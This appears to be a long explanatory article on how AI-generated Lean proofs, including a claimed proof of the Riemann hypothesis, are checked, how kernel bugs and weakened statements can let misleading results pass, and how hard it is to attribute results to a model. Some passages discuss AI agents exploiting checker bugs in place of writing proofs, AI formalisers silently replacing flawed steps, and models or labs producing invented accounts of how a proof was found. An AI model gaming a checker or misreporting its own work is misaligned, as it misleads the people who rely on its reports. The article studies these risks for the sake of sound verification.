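The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in their certificate the following day, and named Lean's official kernel among the checkers of the export. But Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's kernels had not yet produced a verdict on the full export. The kernel stages of comparator hadn't finished either, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for them. The communities may have been counting the replay of the compiled modules, or a run that Maier didn't know about.

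The certificate seems to have come out before anyone had completed the check that Lean's manual recommends for unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The gap is small, because four independent kernels had already accepted the proof by then.

A much shorter proof soon made that check practical. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran comparator on it in its strictest mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. The university's cluster didn't allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the check with the sandbox and got the same result. The five statements are word for word the same as Alpöge's, but the two proofs use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as cautioning that nobody had formally checked that the versions are equivalent. The shorter proof is therefore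 excellent evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't verify the original 17 million lines.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Checking a proof with several kernels protects against a bug in one of them, but not against a flaw in Lean's logic, which all of them would reproduce. Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, wanted a checker with a proof that it would never accept a false statement. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers by the summer of 2026. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a proof, although Breitner had not seen one try without being told to.

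Translating Lean's logic into a system that mathematicians already trust helps to show that the logic is sound. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with proofs based on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. In this kind of translation, each Lean type becomes a set, and the objects of that type become its members. A statement in Lean is a type whose objects are its proofs, so a false statement becomes an empty set. If every step a checker takes respects the translation, the checker can't accept a proof of a false statement, because that proof would have to be a member of an empty set.

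Breitner's first prototype, which he began with Claude in July, applied this idea to one proof at a time. It was a modified version of nanoda that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. A verified checker avoids this extra work because a single proof about the program covers everything the program accepts.

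The guarantee is "relative to set theory", meaning it holds only if set theory contains no contradiction. Lean's logic is as strong as the standard axioms of set theory plus an assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist, so a soundness proof for all of Lean needs an assumption of similar strength. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, but mathematicians have worked with these axioms for decades without finding a contradiction. A proof about a checker's code also doesn't cover the compiler or the processor that runs it. Using both con-leche, which is written in Lean, and con-ron, which is written in Rust, helps because they go through different compilers.

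### Who can afford to check?

Checking the Riemann proof takes much less computing than compiling it. Sutherland offers the export as a 7.7 GB download, so a reader with Lean installed doesn't need to compile any of the 17 million lines. Con-leche then checks the export in under four minutes on a large server. The check needs 50 GB of memory, which few laptops can spare, but many university departments have a machine that can, and others can rent one.

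These readers don't have to trust Sutherland's copy of the proof, because a file that passes against the right challenge proves the theorem wherever it came from. In principle, only one person has to do the computationally demanding compilation and everyone else can check the result, but dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export.

Buzzard had to compile the Fermat code from source, and he depended on Anthropic for the hardware. A borrowed machine is a weaker basis for an independent check, because its owner could in theory control what the borrower sees. Deceiving him would have been a foolish risk, since the code was public and anyone with a similar machine could have exposed it, though fewer people have a machine with 500 GB of memory than one with 50 GB. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* lists comparator and nanoda as external checkers of the proof, and Anthropic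 reported that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of Fermat, but both are the company's reports about its own result.

The Riemann checks weren't entirely independent of Anthropic either. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran theirs with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which could have made mistakes or misreported a result. Sutherland published logs, hashes and the commands needed to repeat the main checks, so a sceptic can run them without Claude. Rubinstein published scripts and a dated record of the problems encountered.

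Understanding the proof takes much more work than checking it. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but didn't fully prove any of them.

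## How can a result pass the checker and still mislead?

A result that passes its checks can still mislead people if the checker has a bug that lets a bad proof through, or if the proof is sound but proves something other than what readers think it does. Both happened in 2026. Lean's developers fixed most of the bugs within days, but no software can guarantee that a formal theorem matches its author's description in words.

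### A false proof that Lean accepted

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's code had no gaps marked `sorry`, but Lean accepted it only because of a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator and lead developer, explains what went wrong.

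Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a small proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. A kernel that accepts such a proof will accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If A is both true and false, then "A or B" is true for any statement B, because A is true. But A is also false, so B must be true. Someone could have used the same bug to "prove" either the Collatz conjecture or its negation.

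The fault was that the kernel did not fully check one complicated kind of type definition. An earlier stage of Lean checks the part the kernel missed, so nobody would run into the bug by accident, but a program can skip that stage and send a definition straight to the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

Comparator did not stop this attack, according to the release notes for the fix, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Its sandbox kept malicious code away from the check, but Comparator then gave the exported proof to the same faulty kernel. Comparator did protect its users from a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

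Soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more bugs by searching the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The August release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five bugs that could let a false proof through, including the two from July, and a sixth that possibly could. Two of the five affected people who used comparator with Lean's kernel alone. The September release fixed three more bugs, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits their discovery to adversarial testing with AI. People working with AI also found seven bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq.

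OpenAI released its ten Lean-checked results on 1 August, four days after the Collatz fix. A reader who checked them with a copy of Lean from the previous week was using a kernel that could accept a proof of a contradiction. That doesn't cast much doubt on the ten results, since a proof that exploited the bug would fail in the new version. But "checked in Lean" is a complete description only if it includes which version and which kernels were used.

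### Was a second kernel any use?

Nanoda, the main independent kernel, did not have the Collatz bug, but Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs. The old nanoda wrongly accepted the part that Lean's kernel failed to check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

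Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare won't start either.

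Two days later, however, de Moura showed that Nanoda caught every mistake Selsam had found, including one that got past comparator with Lean's kernel alone. These were tests rather than attempts to pass off a false theorem, but they show that a second kernel can catch real errors. An attacker now has to find a bug in each kernel and build one proof that exploits them all. This protection is limited when kernels share code. Lean4lean, another kernel, used code adapted from Lean's for the relevant types and had the same bug.

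Paulson's own remedy is to put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated types, and each rule could contain an error. Isabelle's developers instead construct such types from a few basic axioms. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction, because a much simpler kernel still checks every step. Lean's developers have partly accepted the point. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reported that Arthur Adjedj was writing simpler kernels for Lean.

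A false proof can also bypass the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines by exploiting a bug in the software that turns Lean code into fast programs. For one extreme input, the fast version of a text-handling function gave a different answer from its logical definition, which was enough to derive a contradiction. However, authors who rely on a fast program's answer have to add an axiom that assumes the answer is correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* points out that the command `#print axioms` immediately reveals this extra axiom.

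Breitner had seen no AI agent exploit such bugs unasked, but some people expect it to happen. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a $256 bet on whether a flawed proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a bug or a subtly wrong statement.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

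Xena's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because it lets all the numbers be 0, so anyone who tries to prove it will eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the theorem can still be proved.

*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version handles primes and arithmetic correctly, but it requires only that subtracting the even number from the sum of the two primes leaves 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20. They also work for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels in an online version of comparator accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 was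 the right answer for only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested.

The kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem is true as written. Comparator couldn't catch the problem either, since it tests whether a proof matches a given statement, and here the statement itself was misleading. Sonny gives other examples in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*. One file proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only number is 0. Another proves it after changing the meaning of the plus sign, and a third defines "prime" so loosely that 1 qualifies. All three pass Lean's kernel and nanoda, and only a person who reads the definitions would notice the problem.

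People and AI models also make such mistakes by accident. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes a session in which the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the Lean expression `12 ^ (1 / 7)`, intending the seventh root of 12, which is about 1.43. Lean treated 1 / 7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, and 12 to the power 0 is 1. The code compiled without an error.

### Code that covers part of a paper

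A formal theorem can also be correct and clearly stated but fall short of the paper's main claim. In about 38 OpenAI papers, the Lean code does not state the main theorem. In one of them, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, with no restriction on the dimension or other properties of the objects involved. Xena found that the main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. That is an impressive result, but the code does not establish the conjecture.

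OpenAI had presented each file only as Lean code accompanying a paper, and Xena's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. But a reader who sees a famous conjecture, a paper and a file that compiles could easily assume the file proves the conjecture.

The Lean code for the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also covers only part of what OpenAI claims, but that part is the most important. It gives one counterexample, which would refute the conjecture even if the papers were wrong that there are infinitely many. The headline claim about Lech's conjecture, however, depends entirely on the part that Lean has not checked.

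### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

In September OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force can "blow up", meaning that a smoothly flowing fluid can stop being smooth after a finite time. The company published a long paper and a Lean proof. Thomas Hales, who led the formalisation of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, included the result in a list of formalised theorems in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). But three mathematicians found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the argument in the paper.

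In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) first use a school-level example to show how a valid Lean proof can hide an error in the argument it was meant to formalize. The theorem is that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to put the argument into Lean, it found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

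When an AI model formalises a proof, the result can differ from the original argument, because the model revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem and the test doesn't reward keeping the original reasoning. If a step in the original is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it.

In OpenAI's paper, one of the mismatches concerns a lemma about an operation *N*, which differentiates a function in a fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the result can be when *N* is undone. Write ‖*G*‖ᵣ for the largest size reached by a function *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*. The two versions are:

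- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The paper's version requires bounds on four more derivatives of *F* than it controls in the result, and the Lean version requires five. Both proofs break *F* into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers *k*. Undoing *N* can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by roughly |*k*|ᵐ. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Multiplying these factors leaves (1 + |*k*|)⁻³. In two dimensions, the sum over all waves is finite if the exponent is below −2, so −3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4, so it needs a fifth derivative.

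The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about *F*. But *F* is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order. The other mismatch described in detail is in a step towards showing that two solutions are identical. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between their velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The Lean proof reaches its bound by a different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

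Bastounis and his colleagues conclude that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but that the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their conclusion is well supported. The kernel checks every step from the axioms to the final theorem, and every lemma used along the way is in the code, so a different lemma in the paper can't invalidate the result. The theorem therefore stands as long as its formal statement is right, and neither mismatch gives a reason to doubt that statement. But anyone who used the paper's four-derivative bound elsewhere would be relying on something that Lean had not checked.

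They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. But a result about all possible texts is weak evidence of how hard it is to compare one lemma with its code. ChatGPT identified each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes, after the researchers told it where to look.

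A mismatch between a paper's argument and its Lean proof can also mislead readers about what a hidden model can do. Suppose one AI system writes a flawed argument and another repairs it while producing the Lean code. The theorem would be true, but the paper would misrepresent how it was proved, and readers might credit the first system with a proof it never had. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to study whether AI formalisers silently repair invalid steps.

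### Two scores for each theorem

The word "verified" covers both a complete proof of the intended theorem and a complete proof of something else. Mickus and Petkevičius propose giving each claim two scores from 0 to 4. The technical score measures how complete the proof is:

- 0: an argument in ordinary language
- 1: a formal statement with no finished proof
- 2: a proof that still depends on unfinished lemmas, or falls short in some other technical way
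- 3: a complete proof that the kernel accepts
- 4: a complete proof that also meets Mathlib's standards and has passed review by its maintainers

The credited score can't be higher than the technical score, and it depends on how well a person finds that the statement matches the original claim. A faithful statement keeps its full technical score, a special case can earn at most 2, and a weaker statement earns 0. For example, the average of two non-negative numbers is always at least the square root of their product. If an AI model added the condition that both numbers are at least 1, a complete proof would have a technical score of 3 but a credited score of 0.

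They tested the system on a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying large whole numbers. The campaign had ten goals, called missions, and ran on Prove2Me, the platform Anthropic had used for Fermat. The table shows what they found in mid-November.

| Missions | Status on the platform | Technical score | Credited score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three constructions by OpenAI | Proved | 3 | 3 | The statements cover the full claim |
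| Two later improvements | Proved | 3 | 2 | The proofs cover only fixed numerical cases |
| Two further improvements | Open | 2 | 2 | They share one unfinished step |
| Three proposals for larger gains | Open | 1 or 2 | 0 | The proposals rest on five unproved assumptions, which the formal targets leave out |

The platform listed 88% of the campaign's individual entries as proved, but only three of the ten missions had a complete proof of their full claim. The zeros in the last row are for three targets that nobody had claimed to prove. Mickus and Petkevičius gave them 0 because the existing proposals don't support such strong statements.

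DeepSeek's session on one of those three targets shows how a count of theorems can mislead. The model produced 21 theorems that the platform accepted, but none brought the target closer to a proof. It spent several turns on lemmas about the wrong arrangement of data before opening the project file that would have corrected the mistake.

The audit has its own weaknesses. A single person judged the statements, and the scores rely on the platform's proof checks, which Mickus and Petkevičius did not repeat. The audit also covers only one campaign, so the proportions may differ in other campaigns.

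### Can AI models detect weakened statements?

People can't carefully read the statements of thousands of new theorems, so several groups have tried using AI models to do it. One of their tools, LeanTrail, matches each claim in a paper with the Lean code that is supposed to prove it. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes an easily missed mismatch in which a paper's claim requires a single constant that works for all values of two quantities, but the Lean version lets the constant change with them. The Lean version can therefore be true even if the paper's claim is false, just as every number has a larger one although no single number is larger than all the others.

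AI judges make mistakes on statements like these. According to Mickus and Petkevičius, LeanTrail's developers found that on a 98-item test set, when Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged a claim to be fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the Lean statement was weaker than the claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol never made this error, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that were fully formalised. GPT-6 Sol would therefore be the better choice for an outsider who wants to avoid false assurance, but they would have to reread nearly half of the good statements.

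Combining different tests should work better than asking one model for a verdict. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing the programmer's comments, so that a judge can compare the two English versions. The system also tries the statement on particular numbers and looks for theorems that are true only because their conditions can never be met. The numerical test would probably catch Karazoupis's fake Goldbach theorem, since trying 20 is enough to expose it. But numerical tests are little use for theorems about infinite objects that nobody can compute with, and *Beyond LLM Judge* acknowledges that no single check can establish that a statement is faithful.

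### What the defences leave open

The best protection against a misleading formal statement is to use one that someone else wrote before the proof existed. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis gave Alpöge's proof this protection, and Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of formal conjectures that others can use in the same way. But this works only for questions that people have already asked. Most of the theorems in OpenAI's October papers had no earlier formal statement, so the company had to supply its own. Independent authors can also make mistakes, as Loeffler did when he left a condition out of the first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis.

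Checking a proof with several kernels gives good protection against kernel bugs, and Lean now makes it easy. In October de Moura announced that one command, `lake check --paranoid`, would run a proof through Lean's own kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. But one public Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura wrote that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments of that size. If the largest proofs are too big for a second kernel, readers will have to trust the first one.

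Someone still has to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses, since only these can make the statement misleading. The lemmas inside a complete proof can be as strange as they like, as long as the kernel accepts them. This leaves very little to read for the Riemann hypothesis, but thousands of lines for the classification of finite simple groups or the Hodge conjecture. Running another kernel doesn't reduce that reading, because every kernel would accept the same wrong definition.

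## Does a correct result show that the model produced it?

A proof file contains no reliable record of who or what produced it, and the checks on the Riemann proof could not establish this either. Readers can use the hashes that Sutherland published to confirm that they have the file he checked, but not to find out who wrote it. The certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities covers only the statement and the validity of the proof. In it, the communities congratulate Alpöge and don't mention Claude, although he had announced the proof as joint work.

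A file's length can help show whether a machine wrote it. Williams wrote that 17 million lines is probably more Lean than people have ever written, so a machine almost certainly wrote most of the code. But a person may still have found the argument, because AI models can also put human arguments into Lean, as Claude did with Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Suppose a laboratory announces that its model has proved a theorem. The same file could exist even if:

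- an expert supplied the main idea and the model worked out the details
- someone had already published a proof, or shown an unfinished one to colleagues
- the model needed a system built for the task, as Claude needed Prove2Me for its first proof of Fermat
- the proof was the only success in thousands of runs
- the successful run cost millions of dollars

A reader would think differently of the model in each case. The use of unpublished work is especially contentious. According to Scientific American, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using, and OpenAI denied this.

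### The Erdős problems of October 2025

A laboratory can also misdescribe a result without meaning to deceive anyone. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that he described as previously unsolved, and had made partial progress on another 11. The Decoder observed that the wording made it sound as though the model had produced the proofs independently, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

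In fact, GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Futurism reports. When Bloom marked a problem as open, he meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Lean could not have prevented this mistake, since it doesn't check whether a proof is new. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but it is a different ability from solving open problems.

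OpenAI took more care in May 2026, when it announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the company published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom. His support was especially credible because he had publicly corrected the company seven months earlier. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found its new bound on the zeta zeros.

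These precautions make an honest mistake less likely, but they can't rule one out. A search can miss an earlier proof, and even Bloom's list had missed some. A model may also have learned an obscure argument in training without anyone at the company knowing. Outside mathematicians can judge whether a proof is correct and seems new, but those who only read the paper haven't seen how the model found it.

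### Who did what in the Riemann proof?

Alpöge described his work with Claude in a letter that he released with the Lean code. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter at length. Alpöge takes credit for the direction, writing that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and then guided them to the right comparable situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

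His main example of Claude's contribution builds on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a relative of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns curves over finite number systems. The task is to estimate how many points a curve has. One way to limit the number is to find a function that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if it equals zero at every point, there are at most 100 points. But a zero can count more than once, as *x* = 0 counts twice for *x*². The number of times it counts is called its multiplicity. If the degree-100 polynomial has a zero of multiplicity ten at every point, there are at most ten points, so a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

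Mathematicians test for multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which is a thousand lifts if *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

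The letter also includes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, four days before the announcement. The first entry is a "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz says OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day it released its 722 papers. Alpöge wrote that he had recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as a version of Stepanov's without multiplicity. So one of the ideas that led to Anthropic's most famous result seems to have come from a competitor's model.

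Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge called it rough. He warned that where Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. He also admitted he had little mastery of the advanced number theory the proof relies on. His limited knowledge makes it easier to believe that Claude did the technical work, but it also means he could not fully judge how Claude did it. The letter thanks 17 people by name and leaves the description of their contributions to a later paper.

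The evidence about how the work was divided is therefore Alpöge's recollection and a summary by Claude. Alpöge has an interest in both his own reputation and that of his employer's product, so it's hard to say which way any bias would run. Certification of the proof doesn't show how the work was divided, which version of Claude he used, how many approaches failed, how much computing they took, or whether Claude could have found the proof without him. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

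### Fuller accounts from the laboratories

Anthropic's account of the zeta bound, which includes the opening prompt, subagents and token count, is much more informative. Sumner, who prompted Claude, is not a mathematician, so he probably could not have supplied the central idea.

Even so, the company describes Sumner's role in two ways. According to the announcement, he left the mathematical choices to Claude and mostly sent messages such as "believe in yourself". Anthropic's paper, which lists Claude as the author, credits Claude with the argument and its verification, but adds that Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation". Guiding an investigation sounds like more than encouragement. Readers could judge which description is more accurate if they had a complete log of his messages.

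According to the announcement, Claude combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by several other mathematicians, including Dan Goldston. Goldston was also one of the two outside experts who examined the result, so he was well placed to see what Claude had added.

OpenAI said less about its ten results in August. It credited its model with the arguments and wrote that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how people and the system had contributed. It was less clear about the Lean code, crediting the model with formalising the arguments in one passage and saying in another that staff helped. OpenAI called the ten results a "selection" but didn't give the prompts or say how many problems the model had tried.

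In October, OpenAI named only itself as each paper's author. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects that this makes the mathematicians who worked on the results anonymous. Readers therefore have no named person to ask whether someone gave the model a hint.

Some mathematicians want stricter rules. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed accounts of how researchers used AI. Researchers would find it harder to be vague, but readers would still be relying on their honesty. For example, Kretschmer discloses at the start of his essay that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, among other things, and that he wrote all the text himself, but readers can't confirm this from the essay.

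### What could a determined deceiver fake?

A laboratory that wanted to pass off its staff's proof as the work of its model could give the model the finished proof and ask for a realistic record of the discovery, complete with dead ends. If the model had done most of the work, the laboratory could delete the messages in which an expert helped. A full transcript gives outsiders more chances to notice a contradiction, since they can rerun the code and compare the output, but a careful deceiver could also run the code to make sure the output matches.

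The transcripts for the zeta bound are incomplete. Anthropic prints one subagent's messages and documents word for word, apart from marked redactions, but replaces most of the other steps in that transcript with short summaries and prints only one script in full. Claude wrote the accompanying notes afterwards. Another account, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, is a version of the logs that Claude rewrote "for readability", and it warns that nobody has independently verified its mathematics. Anthropic discloses all this editing. The documents are valuable to anyone studying how the model works, but they can't prove that it worked alone.

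Summaries of a model's reasoning are even easier to fake, because a model can write a convincing account of how it found a proof that someone else gave it. Anyone can also make up a dollar figure or a token count. Outsiders can't audit OpenAI's figure of $2,000 or Anthropic's figure of 31 million tokens, and even an accurate figure could mislead them if it left out the failed runs.

The value of an outside witness depends on what the witness sees. Goldston and Conrey examined the paper on the zeta bound, but the paper would be just as correct if a person had found the argument. They would have learned more about the model by bringing their own unpublished problems and watching it work. A dishonest laboratory might have experts secretly helping, but those experts would have to solve the problems as fast as the model supposedly could. If witnesses brought hard problems from ten fields and received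 a Lean proof of each within three hours, hidden mathematicians would be a far-fetched explanation. Such a test would be excellent evidence of what the model could do, but it would not prove that the model produced an earlier result.

Many more people can test a model once it is released, as they could with Claude Fable 5 after Alpöge used it to find the Jacobian counterexample. With an unreleased model, people have to wait for its release, and by then the laboratory may have trained it on the published answer, deliberately or not. Failure to repeat the result wouldn't prove fraud, because the original run might have been lucky or used far more computing. New problems of similar difficulty are a better test, because a laboratory would struggle to fake success on problems that strangers choose after the release.

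Laboratories also have reputations to protect. The Erdős claim collapsed quickly because the earlier solutions were public and Bloom knew what "open" meant on his site. If a laboratory hid an expert's help, there might be no public evidence of it, and someone inside would have to speak up. Faking an entire famous proof would require its real discoverers to give up the credit and keep quiet, which seems unlikely. Leaving out a useful hint or a few hundred failed runs requires much less secrecy and is easier to explain away. The fear of being caught is therefore a good reason to doubt large frauds, but not small omissions. Cryptographic proofs or signed records from secure hardware could in principle reduce the need to trust the laboratory.

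### Could people have done it without AI?

Some results are so difficult that a hidden human author may seem too unlikely to consider. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. Anyone who proved it could expect fame and a million-dollar prize, so they would have little reason to give the credit to a company's software. Williams reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

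Masullo's draft is a good test of this argument. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, described the draft as "all human, with no AI". He wrote that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". Masullo was to spend a year at Stanford polishing the text before it was announced. So respected mathematicians thought that someone might have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI, and most outsiders did not know this. An outsider who was sure the day before that nobody was close to a proof would have had little basis for that confidence.

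According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours, and Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself considers it far from ready. It also takes a different approach from Alpöge's proof. So the draft shows only that serious attempts on the most famous problems can stay private for months. It is not a finished human proof that a company could have presented as its model's work.

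The manuscript can't prove Vakil's statement that Masullo used no AI, just as a correct result can't prove that a model produced it. But Conrad had given extensive feedback on the draft over several months, and Masullo was still incorporating it. An expert who sees an argument develop over months has better evidence of where it came from than someone who sees only the finished text.

The difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis is a good reason to believe that AI was essential to Alpöge's proof. The size of OpenAI's October release supports a similar conclusion, because faking it would have taken a secret team of specialists in many fields. Neither fact shows that a model worked alone, and Alpöge says that Claude did not. The difficulty of a result also doesn't show which model was used, since a company could have used a public model with a lot of expert help, an unreleased one with very little,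 or several models together. When Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other, readers had good reason to believe that AI had found both, but they had only the companies' word for which models had done it.

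## Can cryptography or secure hardware tie an output to a hidden model?

Two techniques could give readers stronger evidence than a company's word about which model produced a result. A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular output ("inference" means running a trained model). An attestation is a signed report from secure hardware that identifies which program ran on which data. Proofs of inference now work for large models, but only on short texts and with a great deal of computation. Attestation could cover a run that lasts for days, but readers would have to trust the company that made the chips.

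### Proving what a model computed

Both techniques start with a commitment, a short published code that fixes the model's weights without showing them. A good commitment is hiding and binding. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) defines hiding to mean that nobody can learn anything about the weights from the commitment, and binding to mean that the laboratory can't later find different weights that match it.

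*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes the next step, in which the laboratory runs the model on an input and computes a proof that the committed weights give the resulting output. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to benchmarks. A company would commit to its weights, run the model on public test data and publish proofs of the outputs. Readers could then confirm the score without access to the model.

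The reader doesn't have to repeat the model's work. Most of that work is multiplying matrices, and a random number makes it possible to check a product much faster than computing it. Suppose the laboratory says that:

```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

Wang's system combines the four entries of the answer into one expression, using powers of a random number *z*: 19 + 22*z* + 43*z*² + 50*z*³. If the product is right, this equals (1 + 3*z*²)(5 + 6*z*) + (2 + 4*z*²)(7 + 8*z*) for every *z*, and that second expression uses only the two original matrices. At *z* = 10, both come to 54,539. If the laboratory had written 51 instead of 50, the first expression would come to 55,539. If any entry is wrong, the two expressions agree for at most three values of *z*, so a value drawn at random from billions of possibilities will almost certainly expose the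 mistake.

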